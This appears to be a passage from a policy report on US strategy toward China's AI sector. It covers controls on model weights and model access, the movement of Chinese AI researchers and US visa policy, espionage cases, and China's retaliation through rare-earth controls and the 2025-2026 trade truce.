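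These remedies work best together, and the cheapest should come first. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the things Chinese developers get from the United States because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. The delay at Z.AI suggests that the companies' own defences can help without a new law. Even so, a realistic aim is to make distillation slower, smaller in scale and less reliable.

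### Controls on the models themselves

The government can also restrict access to the models themselves, either as files or as services. Anyone who obtains a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the full model without the developer's permission, whereas distillation copies only some of its abilities, and imperfectly.

#### The rescinded control on weights

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with a presumption of denial for China. Reaching that level would take about 33,000 H200s running for 90 days. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

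The United States probably lost little by this. OpenAI and Anthropic had no plans to send the weights of their best models to China, so the rule mainly affected how the companies stored weights in data centres abroad. The main danger is theft, which was already illegal. A licence requirement does little to prevent it because the files are small. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter and fit on a portable drive.

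Security at the companies therefore matters more than export paperwork. Lohn suggests that Congress require AI developers to give assurances that they can protect what they build before they receive government help with energy, water and construction permits.

#### The June 2026 order

The Commerce Department went much further in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States. The reported reason was that the models were good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI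 Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order came on June 12 and the models returned on July 1.

The order was a poor way to limit China because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies. The only Chinese users the order cut off were those with false identities, and they lost access for less than three weeks, as did everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode showed other countries that Washington can revoke their access to American AI within days, whatever their alliances. They recommend that smaller countries hedge with open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese.

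The order showed that the government is willing to treat access to a model as an export. When BIS restricted rented chips in November, it still regulated their delivery rather than their remote use. A narrower order could require licences only for access to the most dangerous abilities and exempt customers whose identity the developer has verified. Companies would need time to build the checks, and Anthropic didn't have that time in June.

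Keeping a model from the public gives China more reason to steal it. When Anthropic first announced its Mythos model, it gave access only to selected organisations. Lohn pointed out in April that this left China with no way to find out what Mythos could do except to steal it. A developer that withholds its best model to prevent distillation therefore has to guard the weights more closely.

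## Attracting, keeping or excluding Chinese AI researchers

An engineer who has spent three years at a leading AI company knows which training methods worked, which failed and what each cost to try. Export licensing can't recover that knowledge if the engineer later takes a job in Beijing. The United States can try to draw researchers away from China, keep the Chinese researchers it already has, or exclude some of them to prevent them from learning anything useful that they could take back to China.

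Attracting and keeping Chinese researchers means giving Chinese citizens jobs in American laboratories, where they see the knowledge that exclusion would protect. Exclusion leaves them in China, probably working for a Chinese university or company. It may also drive away researchers it doesn't target, who leave or never apply after seeing colleagues refused visas or questioned by the FBI. The people most worth recruiting, such as engineers who have built models at Alibaba, often have the work histories that worry security officials.

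### Where Chinese AI researchers train and work

The best-known figures come from NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, picked 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 at random and traced the careers of their 675 authors, classing each as Chinese, American and so on by where they took their first degree. It repeated the study for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give the results:

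| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Worked or studied at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked or studied at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

In 2019, 56% of the Chinese-origin authors were at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. The 2022 study doesn't give that split, but if almost everyone at a Chinese institution had also studied in China, roughly 28 of every 48 Chinese-origin authors, or nearly 60%, were at Chinese institutions. The same method gives 38% for 2019, very close to the actual 37%. So China seems to have kept a much larger share of its best researchers within three years, although pandemic travel restrictions probably account for some of the change.

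Researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-origin authors who had been at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Because the group was only 100 people, the true rate of departure to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%. The result is in line with older data, which runs through 2018. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* reports that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years.

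The ten who went to China did unusually well there. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to start Moonshot AI.

The follow-up covers people who were already publishing at the top level in 2019, so it can't show whether students who arrived in 2022 will stay. It misses engineers who don't publish, and they do much of the work on commercial models. It also assigns each institution to the country of its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed at a US institution.

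#### The people who built DeepSeek's models

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Stanford researchers Johnston and Zegart, traced the backgrounds of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers in 2025. Only 24% had worked or studied in the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there.

A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors of seven papers. Of the 271 whose careers could be traced, 145, or 53.5%, had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Depending on where the other 85 had worked, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

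Foreign experience seems more common among the company's core researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers belonged to the China-only group. The 80 authors with American experience also had the most citations, averaging 4,108 each. A few famous researchers can inflate such averages, and DeepSeek's own success has raised its authors' citation counts.

Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Their sample consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it naturally includes many who live in China and can't show how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to go home. The figure therefore doesn't contradict the NeurIPS sample, in which 87% stayed. They also found that people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay, but only 13 authors had been there for five years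 or more, too few to support a general rule.

The two studies are consistent. Most Chinese researchers who settle in the United States stay, and China now trains so many that it can build strong models without them. Keeping more Chinese researchers in the United States would help American laboratories more than it would hurt Chinese ones.

### The skills China still lacks

DeepSeek's record suggests that China has no general shortage of AI researchers, but its chip industry is short of workers. Chinese industry forecasts in the early 2020s put that shortfall at more than 200,000, though the hardest jobs to fill are probably far fewer. A memory maker whose high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mostly fails needs a few hundred people who have fixed the same faults before. Universities can't produce them, because people learn this work on a production line.

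Most of those people are in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory technology to CXMT, including a former employee who they say copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Reuters reported the same month that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

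American visa policy has very little effect on these transfers. South Korea and Taiwan have their own laws against leaking industrial technology, and Washington could do more by helping them investigate leaks than by turning away computer science students. The United States has more to protect in chip design and in the software that runs on Nvidia's chips, and many of the experts in those fields work in California.

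### Visas and permanent residence

The Trump administration has tried to make it more expensive or less certain for foreign graduates and skilled workers to stay. Few of these measures mention China, and several were in the courts in late 2026:

| Measure | Whom it mainly affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 fee for H-1B work visas | Workers hired from abroad | Blocked by a court in June 2026; extended for a year in September while the appeal continued |
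| $103,265 H-1B fee | All hires under the annual cap | Proposed in August 2026 |
| $70,000 and $30,000 fees for work after graduation | Foreign graduates of US universities | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Fixed end dates for student stays | Students, especially doctoral students | Paused by a court in September 2026 |

#### Work visas

The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled workers. Companies can together hire up to 65,000 people a year on it, plus 20,000 with advanced American degrees. Universities and some research organisations are exempt from these limits.

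In September 2025 President Trump raised the cost of a new H-1B visa from a few thousand dollars to $100,000. The fee didn't apply to people already in the country on student visas (Singh, 2026, *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*). It therefore did little to push out a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford, but it made recruiting an engineer directly from Beijing much more expensive.

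On June 8, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the $100,000 H-1B visa fee was a tax Congress had never authorised, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A judge in California separately threw out the policies for carrying out the fee because the agencies had skipped required procedures (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). Trump extended the order imposing the fee on September 18 anyway, so the fee could return if the government wins its appeal.

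The Department of Homeland Security has meanwhile proposed its own fee of $103,265. AACOM's *Higher Education Exempt from DHS-Proposed $103,265 H-1B Fee* (2026) notes that it would spare universities and certain research organisations. But it seems to cover students who move into company jobs, whom the first fee left alone. The department expects to raise $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Issues Proposed Rule Imposing $103K Fee on Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*. That is almost exactly $103,265 from each of the 85,000 people hired under the cap:

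85,000 × $103,265 ≈ $8.8 billion

So the department apparently expects companies to fill every place even at that price. Google could afford the fee for a researcher it already pays several hundred thousand dollars a year. A start-up with ten employees might not be able to, and would then lose some of its best candidates to bigger companies or other countries. Chinese citizens receive about an eighth of H-1B approvals, so employers of people from elsewhere, mainly India, would pay most of the cost.

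#### Student visas

Most foreign researchers enter the American system as students. After graduating, they can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and science and engineering graduates can add two more years. The law firm Jackson Hertogs reports that on October 8, 2026, the government proposed a $70,000 fee for OPT and a $30,000 fee for the extension. The fees for a graduate who used both might total $100,000 before an employer applied for an H-1B visa.

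Another rule would replace open-ended student admission with a fixed expiry date. Many graduates would need to extend their stay as well as get a work permit, which could delay or interrupt their jobs, according to Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026). The government originally proposed a four-year limit, and most doctorates take longer. The rule was due to start on September 15, 2026, but a judge paused it the day before (University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*).

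Policy towards Chinese students has swung back and forth. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students", including those in "critical fields". About 280,000 Chinese students were then in the country, according to WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas for many Chinese students*. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

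Students may respond to this uncertainty as much as to any particular rule. New international enrolment fell by 17% in the 2025–26 academic year and graduate enrolment by 12%, according to AAU (2026), an association of leading American research universities. Those figures cover all nationalities and subjects and include the effects of cuts to research funding, so they don't show how much visa policy alone affected Chinese AI students.

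#### Permanent residence

A green card, which gives permanent residence, is the strongest tool for keeping a researcher, because its holder can change employers or start a company without risking deportation. Outstanding researchers can apply without an employer's sponsorship. But US law generally limits each country to about 7% of the employment-based green cards issued in a year, so Chinese applicants in the main category for people with advanced degrees have waited years after qualifying.

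Congress could exempt people with AI doctorates from the country limit. The House passed an exemption for science and engineering doctorates in 2022, but negotiators left it out of the final CHIPS and Science Act. Since December 2025 the government has offered a "gold card", which gives faster processing to applicants who pay $1 million. Few new doctoral graduates have $1 million, but an employer can pay $2 million on their behalf.

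An exemption would cost the government little and would mostly benefit people who have already spent five or more years in American laboratories. Refusing them residence would send their knowledge to China, so the security case for exclusion is weakest for this group. The main objection is that permanent residents can still steal secrets, and a green card lifts some legal limits on what employers may share with them.

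### Excluding students with military links

The main exclusion aimed at Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, issued in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from graduate study or research visits if they have certain ties to an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. These ties include having studied, worked or done research at the organisation, or received funding from it. The White House said the aim was to stop China from using graduate students to steal technology.

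The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). A larger number of people never received one. Georgetown University researchers estimated that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate science and engineering. They assumed that the government would apply the rule to 11 civilian universities on the Commerce Department's export control list. Zhu (2021) reported the estimate in *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, published in China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the subject.

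The proclamation may now cover much more of the AI industry. On June 10, 2026, the Pentagon published a list of 188 alleged Chinese military companies that includes Alibaba and Baidu. In *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, Chodorow Law Offices expects consular officers to use the list when deciding who has forbidden ties. A student who once worked a summer at Alibaba could then be refused a visa to do a doctorate in the United States. The Pentagon listed both companies for their affiliation with China's industry ministry, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

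This would be an odd way to protect AI secrets, because the proclamation covers student and exchange visas but not the H-1B. A former Alibaba engineer could, in principle, take a job at an American AI company but could not study at a university that publishes nearly all its research. An officer could also refuse a visa to a former intern because of links to a company that BIS had reportedly cleared to buy H200s.

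The rule would make more sense if it were based on what applicants had done. Someone who worked on missile guidance at a military university poses a different risk from someone who improved Alibaba's shopping search. But consular officers have only a few minutes for most applications and often can't check what an applicant did in China, so a simple list of institutions appeals to them.

### Limits on what researchers may share or do

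#### Deemed exports

An employer can hire a Chinese researcher without sharing all of its technology. Under the deemed-export rule, a company needs a licence to show a foreign employee any technology that it would need a licence to send to that person's country. Employers must state on an H-1B application whether the job requires such a licence.

The rule covers technical knowledge, such as how to build advanced chipmaking equipment. It doesn't cover published material or university research intended for publication, so most academic AI work is exempt. US permanent residents are exempt too. For everyone else, BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it would treat a Canadian citizen who was born in Shanghai and naturalized later as Canadian.

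BIS has tried not to drive foreign engineers out of American chip companies. When it expanded the AI chip controls in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports (releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States) from the new licence requirements, although older controls still apply to much chip technology. Requiring licences for thousands of employees would have immediately disrupted Nvidia and AMD, and some of those employees could have taken their experience to competitors abroad.

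Deemed-export rules protect AI models less well than they protect chips. A training method that exists only in an AI company's internal documents may be worth billions of dollars and still not appear on any control list. The June 2026 order to Anthropic applied the deemed-export idea to whole models, but for less than three weeks.

#### Americans who help Chinese chipmakers

Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help develop or produce chips at advanced factories in China, even if nothing they handle comes from the United States. Advanced factories are those that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past certain limits. The rule covers acts such as delivering or servicing equipment and approving those deliveries, but not every job at a factory.

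It had an unusually quick effect. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura told American engineers to stop work on some projects. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. In 2023 BIS exempted most Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, which reduced the disruption but allowed more servicing to continue.

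A person can also escape the rule by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule began and had become a Chinese national again by 2025. Few people want to do this, so the rule probably works better on engineers with homes and families in California than on founders whose wealth is in Shanghai.

Giving more Chinese researchers permanent residence would bring them under this rule, which counts green-card holders as Americans. But the rule applies only to chipmaking, so an American doesn't need a licence under it to design language models for DeepSeek.

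### What the China Initiative did

In November 2018 the Justice Department set up the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. It won some serious cases. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

In many of the other cases, prosecutors charged university scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from the American agencies that funded them. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases in all, with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included economic espionage charges. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, although some cases were still open.

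Several of the best-known cases against academics ended without a conviction. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. But Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who isn't of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment scheme. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias, but continued to prosecute espionage.

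Many more researchers were afraid than were prosecuted. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues analysed a separate survey, of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent, and found that roughly six in ten had thought about leaving the United States. An Asian American scholars' group ran that survey, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

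Xie and his colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States. More than 1,400 moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22% more than the year before. Departures to all countries rose by about 75% after 2018.

The initiative probably contributed to that rise in departures, but it is hard to say how much. The pandemic also made family visits nearly impossible, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and visa policy had tightened. The NeurIPS follow-up suggests that AI researchers were less willing to leave than scientists in general. The initiative's academic cases produced few convictions for spying. The House voted to revive the initiative in 2024, but the bill didn't become law.

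### How Beijing recruits researchers and keeps them

China began recruiting scientists from abroad on a large scale in 2008, through the Thousand Talents Plan. The plan offered high salaries, laboratories and housing, sometimes for part-time posts that American universities did not know about. Beijing stopped publicising the plan after American investigators began looking into it, but the recruitment continued. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming, aimed partly at chip experts, offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000.

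That is a lot to a chip engineer at a Dutch or Korean company, but much less to a leading AI researcher in California, whose shares alone may be worth millions. Chinese companies have a better chance of recruiting people who want to lead their own project or live closer to ageing parents.

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without a job offer. It took effect weeks after the United States imposed its $100,000 H-1B fee, but Beijing had announced it in August, before the fee. Chinese citizens don't need a visa to go home, so the K visa can help China attract only foreigners, including emigrants who have taken another nationality. Language, pay and the difficulty of settling permanently will put many of them off.

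Beijing also restricts people who already work in Chinese AI. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. These limits make it harder for American companies to recruit the people with the most to offer. They could also discourage Chinese researchers in the United States from returning to China, because those who do might not be able to leave again.

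### Weighing espionage against lost researchers

AI companies face theft by employees. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer and Chinese citizen, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, so a visa officer could hardly have predicted the theft. Better monitoring inside Google might have caught it earlier.

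American companies depend heavily on Chinese researchers. Seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born in China. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) finds that this reliance has continued despite the crackdown on immigration. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, Simon (2026) argues that closing American universities to Chinese students would weaken the United States more than China.

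The United States also benefits from the work of researchers who leave. When US-trained scientists emigrate, the American share of patents that cite their work falls from about 70% to 50%, which is still five times the share of the country they move to. This is good evidence about published science, but it has less bearing on a company's secret training methods, which don't appear in patent citations.

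An example with invented numbers can put the two risks on the same scale. Suppose 1,000 Chinese citizens apply for American AI doctorates. Five would eventually steal something important, and nine in ten of the other 995 would stay for a long career. The government could exclude everybody, screen applicants well, screen them badly, or admit them all and spend more on security at work:

| Policy | Thefts prevented | Long-term researchers lost | Researchers lost per theft prevented |
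|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all 1,000 | 5 | 896 | 179 |
| Good screening, which rejects four of the five thieves and 10% of the others | 4 | 90 | 22 |
| Poor screening, which rejects 10% of both groups | 0.5 | 90 | 179 |
| Workplace security that stops three thefts and drives away 2% of the others | 3 | 18 | 6 |

If each researcher would have worked in the United States for 20 years, total exclusion loses the country about 3,600 years of research for every theft it prevents. A theft that put a Chinese laboratory of 1,000 people a year ahead would save it 1,000 years of work. Total exclusion would therefore do more harm than good even if each theft were that damaging, while good screening, which loses about 450 years of research per theft prevented, would be worthwhile. Excluded researchers would also do some of their work for Chinese laboratories, which makes exclusion worse.

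If there were 50 thieves instead of five, excluding everyone would lose about 340 years of research for each theft prevented, which would pass the same test. Good screening would still be better, because it would lose only about 40. Poor screening loses as much research per theft prevented as excluding everyone, because it catches thieves no more often than chance. A rule based on where someone studied or once worked is worth having only if theft is much more common among those people than among other applicants.

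The time horizon matters even more, because a student who arrives in 2027 might not finish a doctorate until 2032. Someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power before then should give little weight to losing that student. But a student ban wouldn't protect the secrets that matter in the meantime either, because people already working at AI companies hold them. Ding's case suggests that companies would protect those secrets better by giving employees access only to the files they need, flagging large uploads, and checking for undeclared outside jobs. Companies can apply these measures to all employees, which also protects against theft by Americans.

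## Preparing for Chinese retaliation and bargaining

China can respond to American export controls by withholding materials that American factories need, closing its market to American companies, or investigating those that operate there. It did all three in 2025, and the United States suspended one of its export controls as part of the settlement. Anyone planning a new control therefore has to estimate how China could retaliate and whether Washington would then keep the control in place.

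### What China can withhold or punish

| Chinese measure | How soon it hurts | Industries most exposed | Time to replace what is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on rare earths and magnets | Weeks | Cars, aircraft, weapons, chipmaking | Two or three years for some magnets, probably longer for the heavier metals |
| Ban on gallium and germanium | Months | Radar, fibre optics, night vision | A few years |
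| Loss of market access | Weeks to one growing season | Farming, memory chips | Years, and some customers never return |
| Investigations of US firms | Same day for share prices, months or years for penalties | Chip designers with Chinese sales or pending mergers | No substitute, since the company must settle or leave |

Dysprosium and terbium, two of the 17 metals called rare earths, keep magnets from weakening in a hot motor or missile. Data centres also need these magnets for cooling. China has more than 70% of rare-earth production and nearly 90% of refining capacity, according to *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms* (Kok, 2026). ARI's *The Weakest Link* puts China's share of processing for the heavier rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, at 99% in 2023.

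China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths on April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran short of magnets. Carmakers keep small stocks, so a missing part worth a few dollars can quickly stop a factory. Licensing also lets Chinese officials adjust the pressure without announcing anything, by approving applications faster or slower.

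Yttrium, one of the seven metals, is used in coatings that protect the inside of chipmaking machines. In July 2026, TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* reported a 150-fold price gap for yttrium oxide, apparently between buyers outside and inside China. The Taiwanese site blamed the tightening partly on remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, so American factories may also suffer from disputes that don't involve the United States.

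China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. The ban did less damage than the rare-earth licences. The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of annual output. Buyers also found indirect routes around the ban, a problem BIS has with its chip controls too. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico had surged since the ban.

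China can easily hurt American farmers by restricting access to its market. It normally buys about half of American soybean exports, but it stopped buying for several months in 2025, and the US government later promised farmers $12 billion in aid. In April 2025 China also barred 11 American organisations on its "unreliable entity list" from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Chip companies differ in how much they have to lose. China barred Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023, less than two months after opening a security review. Nvidia is now much harder to hurt this way because only about 2% of its revenue came from China in late 2026.

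Investigations are slower. China's market regulator opened a competition case against Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the memory rule, and took nine months to announce a preliminary finding against it. Under Chinese law, fines can reach 10% of a company's sales in the previous year. The regulator can also delay a merger by not ruling on it. Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in 2023 after waiting 18 months for Chinese approval.

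### The Affiliates Rule and the 2025 truce

Before September 2025, a supplier could usually sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a company on BIS's Entity List without a licence, but had to look for signs that the subsidiary would pass the goods to its parent. On September 29, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that the subsidiary took on the strictest licensing terms that applied to its listed owners. The rule made it much harder to evade the list by setting up a new company, but it also immediately covered thousands of existing subsidiaries.

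China responded on October 9 by adding five more rare earths to its controls, along with processing technology, battery materials and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad, much as the United States does with chips. A magnet made in Germany, for example, would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. China would have reviewed uses in advanced chipmaking case by case.

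Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on October 30. On November 10 both governments suspended their new measures for a year. China's rule on foreign-made magnets was not due to start until December 1, so the threat of it was enough to help win the suspension. Chinese officials probably drafted the package well before September 29, since ten days is very little time to write several detailed rules. The Affiliates Rule may have given them the occasion to use it.

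The two suspensions alone gained the United States nothing. It suspended a rule that it wanted for enforcement, and China suspended controls that it had announced ten days after that rule. The wider settlement was better for Washington, because China also suspended its older ban on gallium and germanium, resumed buying soybeans and, according to the White House, agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. But China kept the measure that had done the most damage, its April licensing requirement for the seven rare earths.

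The Affiliates Rule also covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner was on the Entity List. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, citing fears that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in China, and Honda had to cut production in North America within weeks. China began allowing shipments again only after the truce.

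#### What happened on November 9, 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to extend the truce two months beyond its first deadline and to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). On November 9, the day the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it through January 10, 2027. BIS gave no policy reason, but it said it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking, so it hasn't abandoned the rule.

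China announced a matching extension the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It covers six notices from October 2025, which Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists by number. Several important restrictions were never part of it:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
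| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended through January 27, 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| US rule on chips rented to Chinese firms | In force since November 19, 2026 |

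The truce protects American manufacturers less than it may appear to. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that exporters still need case-by-case licences for dysprosium and terbium. China can slow those licences at any time without formally breaking the truce, and it can restore its October controls in January if talks fail.

### The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026

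On November 16, the Commerce Department released its rule on chips rented to Chinese companies. The rule took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen at the annual summit of Pacific Rim economies.

China objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the Communist Party, so they reliably report the official position.

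The meeting was friendly. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The leaders promised an action plan for a stable relationship and more cooperation on AI and drug control, according to the Chinese account in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on basic AI safety measures. But EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

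Five days later, China extended its expiring suspension of the gallium and germanium ban (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). A researcher at a Commerce Ministry think tank called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China could easily have punished the United States for the chip rule by letting the ban return, but it did not, and it seems to have taken no other countermeasure by early December.

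China's restraint is surprising, because the rule threatens more than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers use. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blame divisions in the American government for the latest controls, and so want to protect their relationship with Trump. China also had more to lose than in September 2025, since retaliation could have brought back American tariffs and the Affiliates Rule. China may be waiting for the January deadline, so a few weeks of restraint are weak evidence that it has accepted the rule.

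Other cases from 2026 suggest that China often matches its response to the provocation. When the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of alleged military companies in June, China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American firms and stopped its government agencies from buying from 46. Analysts told Kok that this was largely symbolic, since US law already prevents companies such as Lockheed Martin from selling weapons to China. In July the European Union sanctioned 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies over Russia, and China restricted exports to 14 European ones (Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026)).

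### Whether to trade controls away

Supporters of bargaining can point to a quick success. In May 2025, when China was issuing rare-earth licences slowly, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after China agreed to speed up the licences. The United States secured magnets for its factories by giving China a few more years of access to software it already had. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also described the 2025 limits on Nvidia's H20 as a negotiating chip.

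In that deal, though, China gave up only a restriction it had imposed three months earlier. The same is true of the October controls. Soybean purchases and the suspension of the older gallium ban went further, but neither limited China's AI industry. China did not, for instance, agree in any of these bargains to accept inspections of imported chips or to act against companies that distil American models. The 2025 cases support only the narrow claim that Washington can trade controls to end a shortage, not the hope that it can trade them for Chinese concessions on AI.

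Opponents argue that security rules lose credibility once the government is willing to trade them away. Companies are less likely to pay for ownership checks if the rule requiring them might be dropped, and Blank Rome advised clients after the suspension to consider whether to keep using the checks they had started to build. Allies have a similar complaint, since the Dutch government will find it harder to justify ending ASML's sales to China if Washington might later trade away its own restrictions. And if China can get controls lifted by withholding rare earths, it has good reason to withhold them again.

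The November rule is evidence against the strongest form of that view. Washington imposed a major new control even though it had traded away the Affiliates Rule a year earlier, and China kept to the truce. But Beijing may suspect that Washington would trade away the new rule too. AsiaOne notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before previous high-level meetings. He also described his officials as split between people who want to be "friendly with China" and people who want "a blowup". The truce also expires before data centres already serving Chinese customers need licences, so Chinese negotiators could ask Washington to weaken the rule before it has had much effect.

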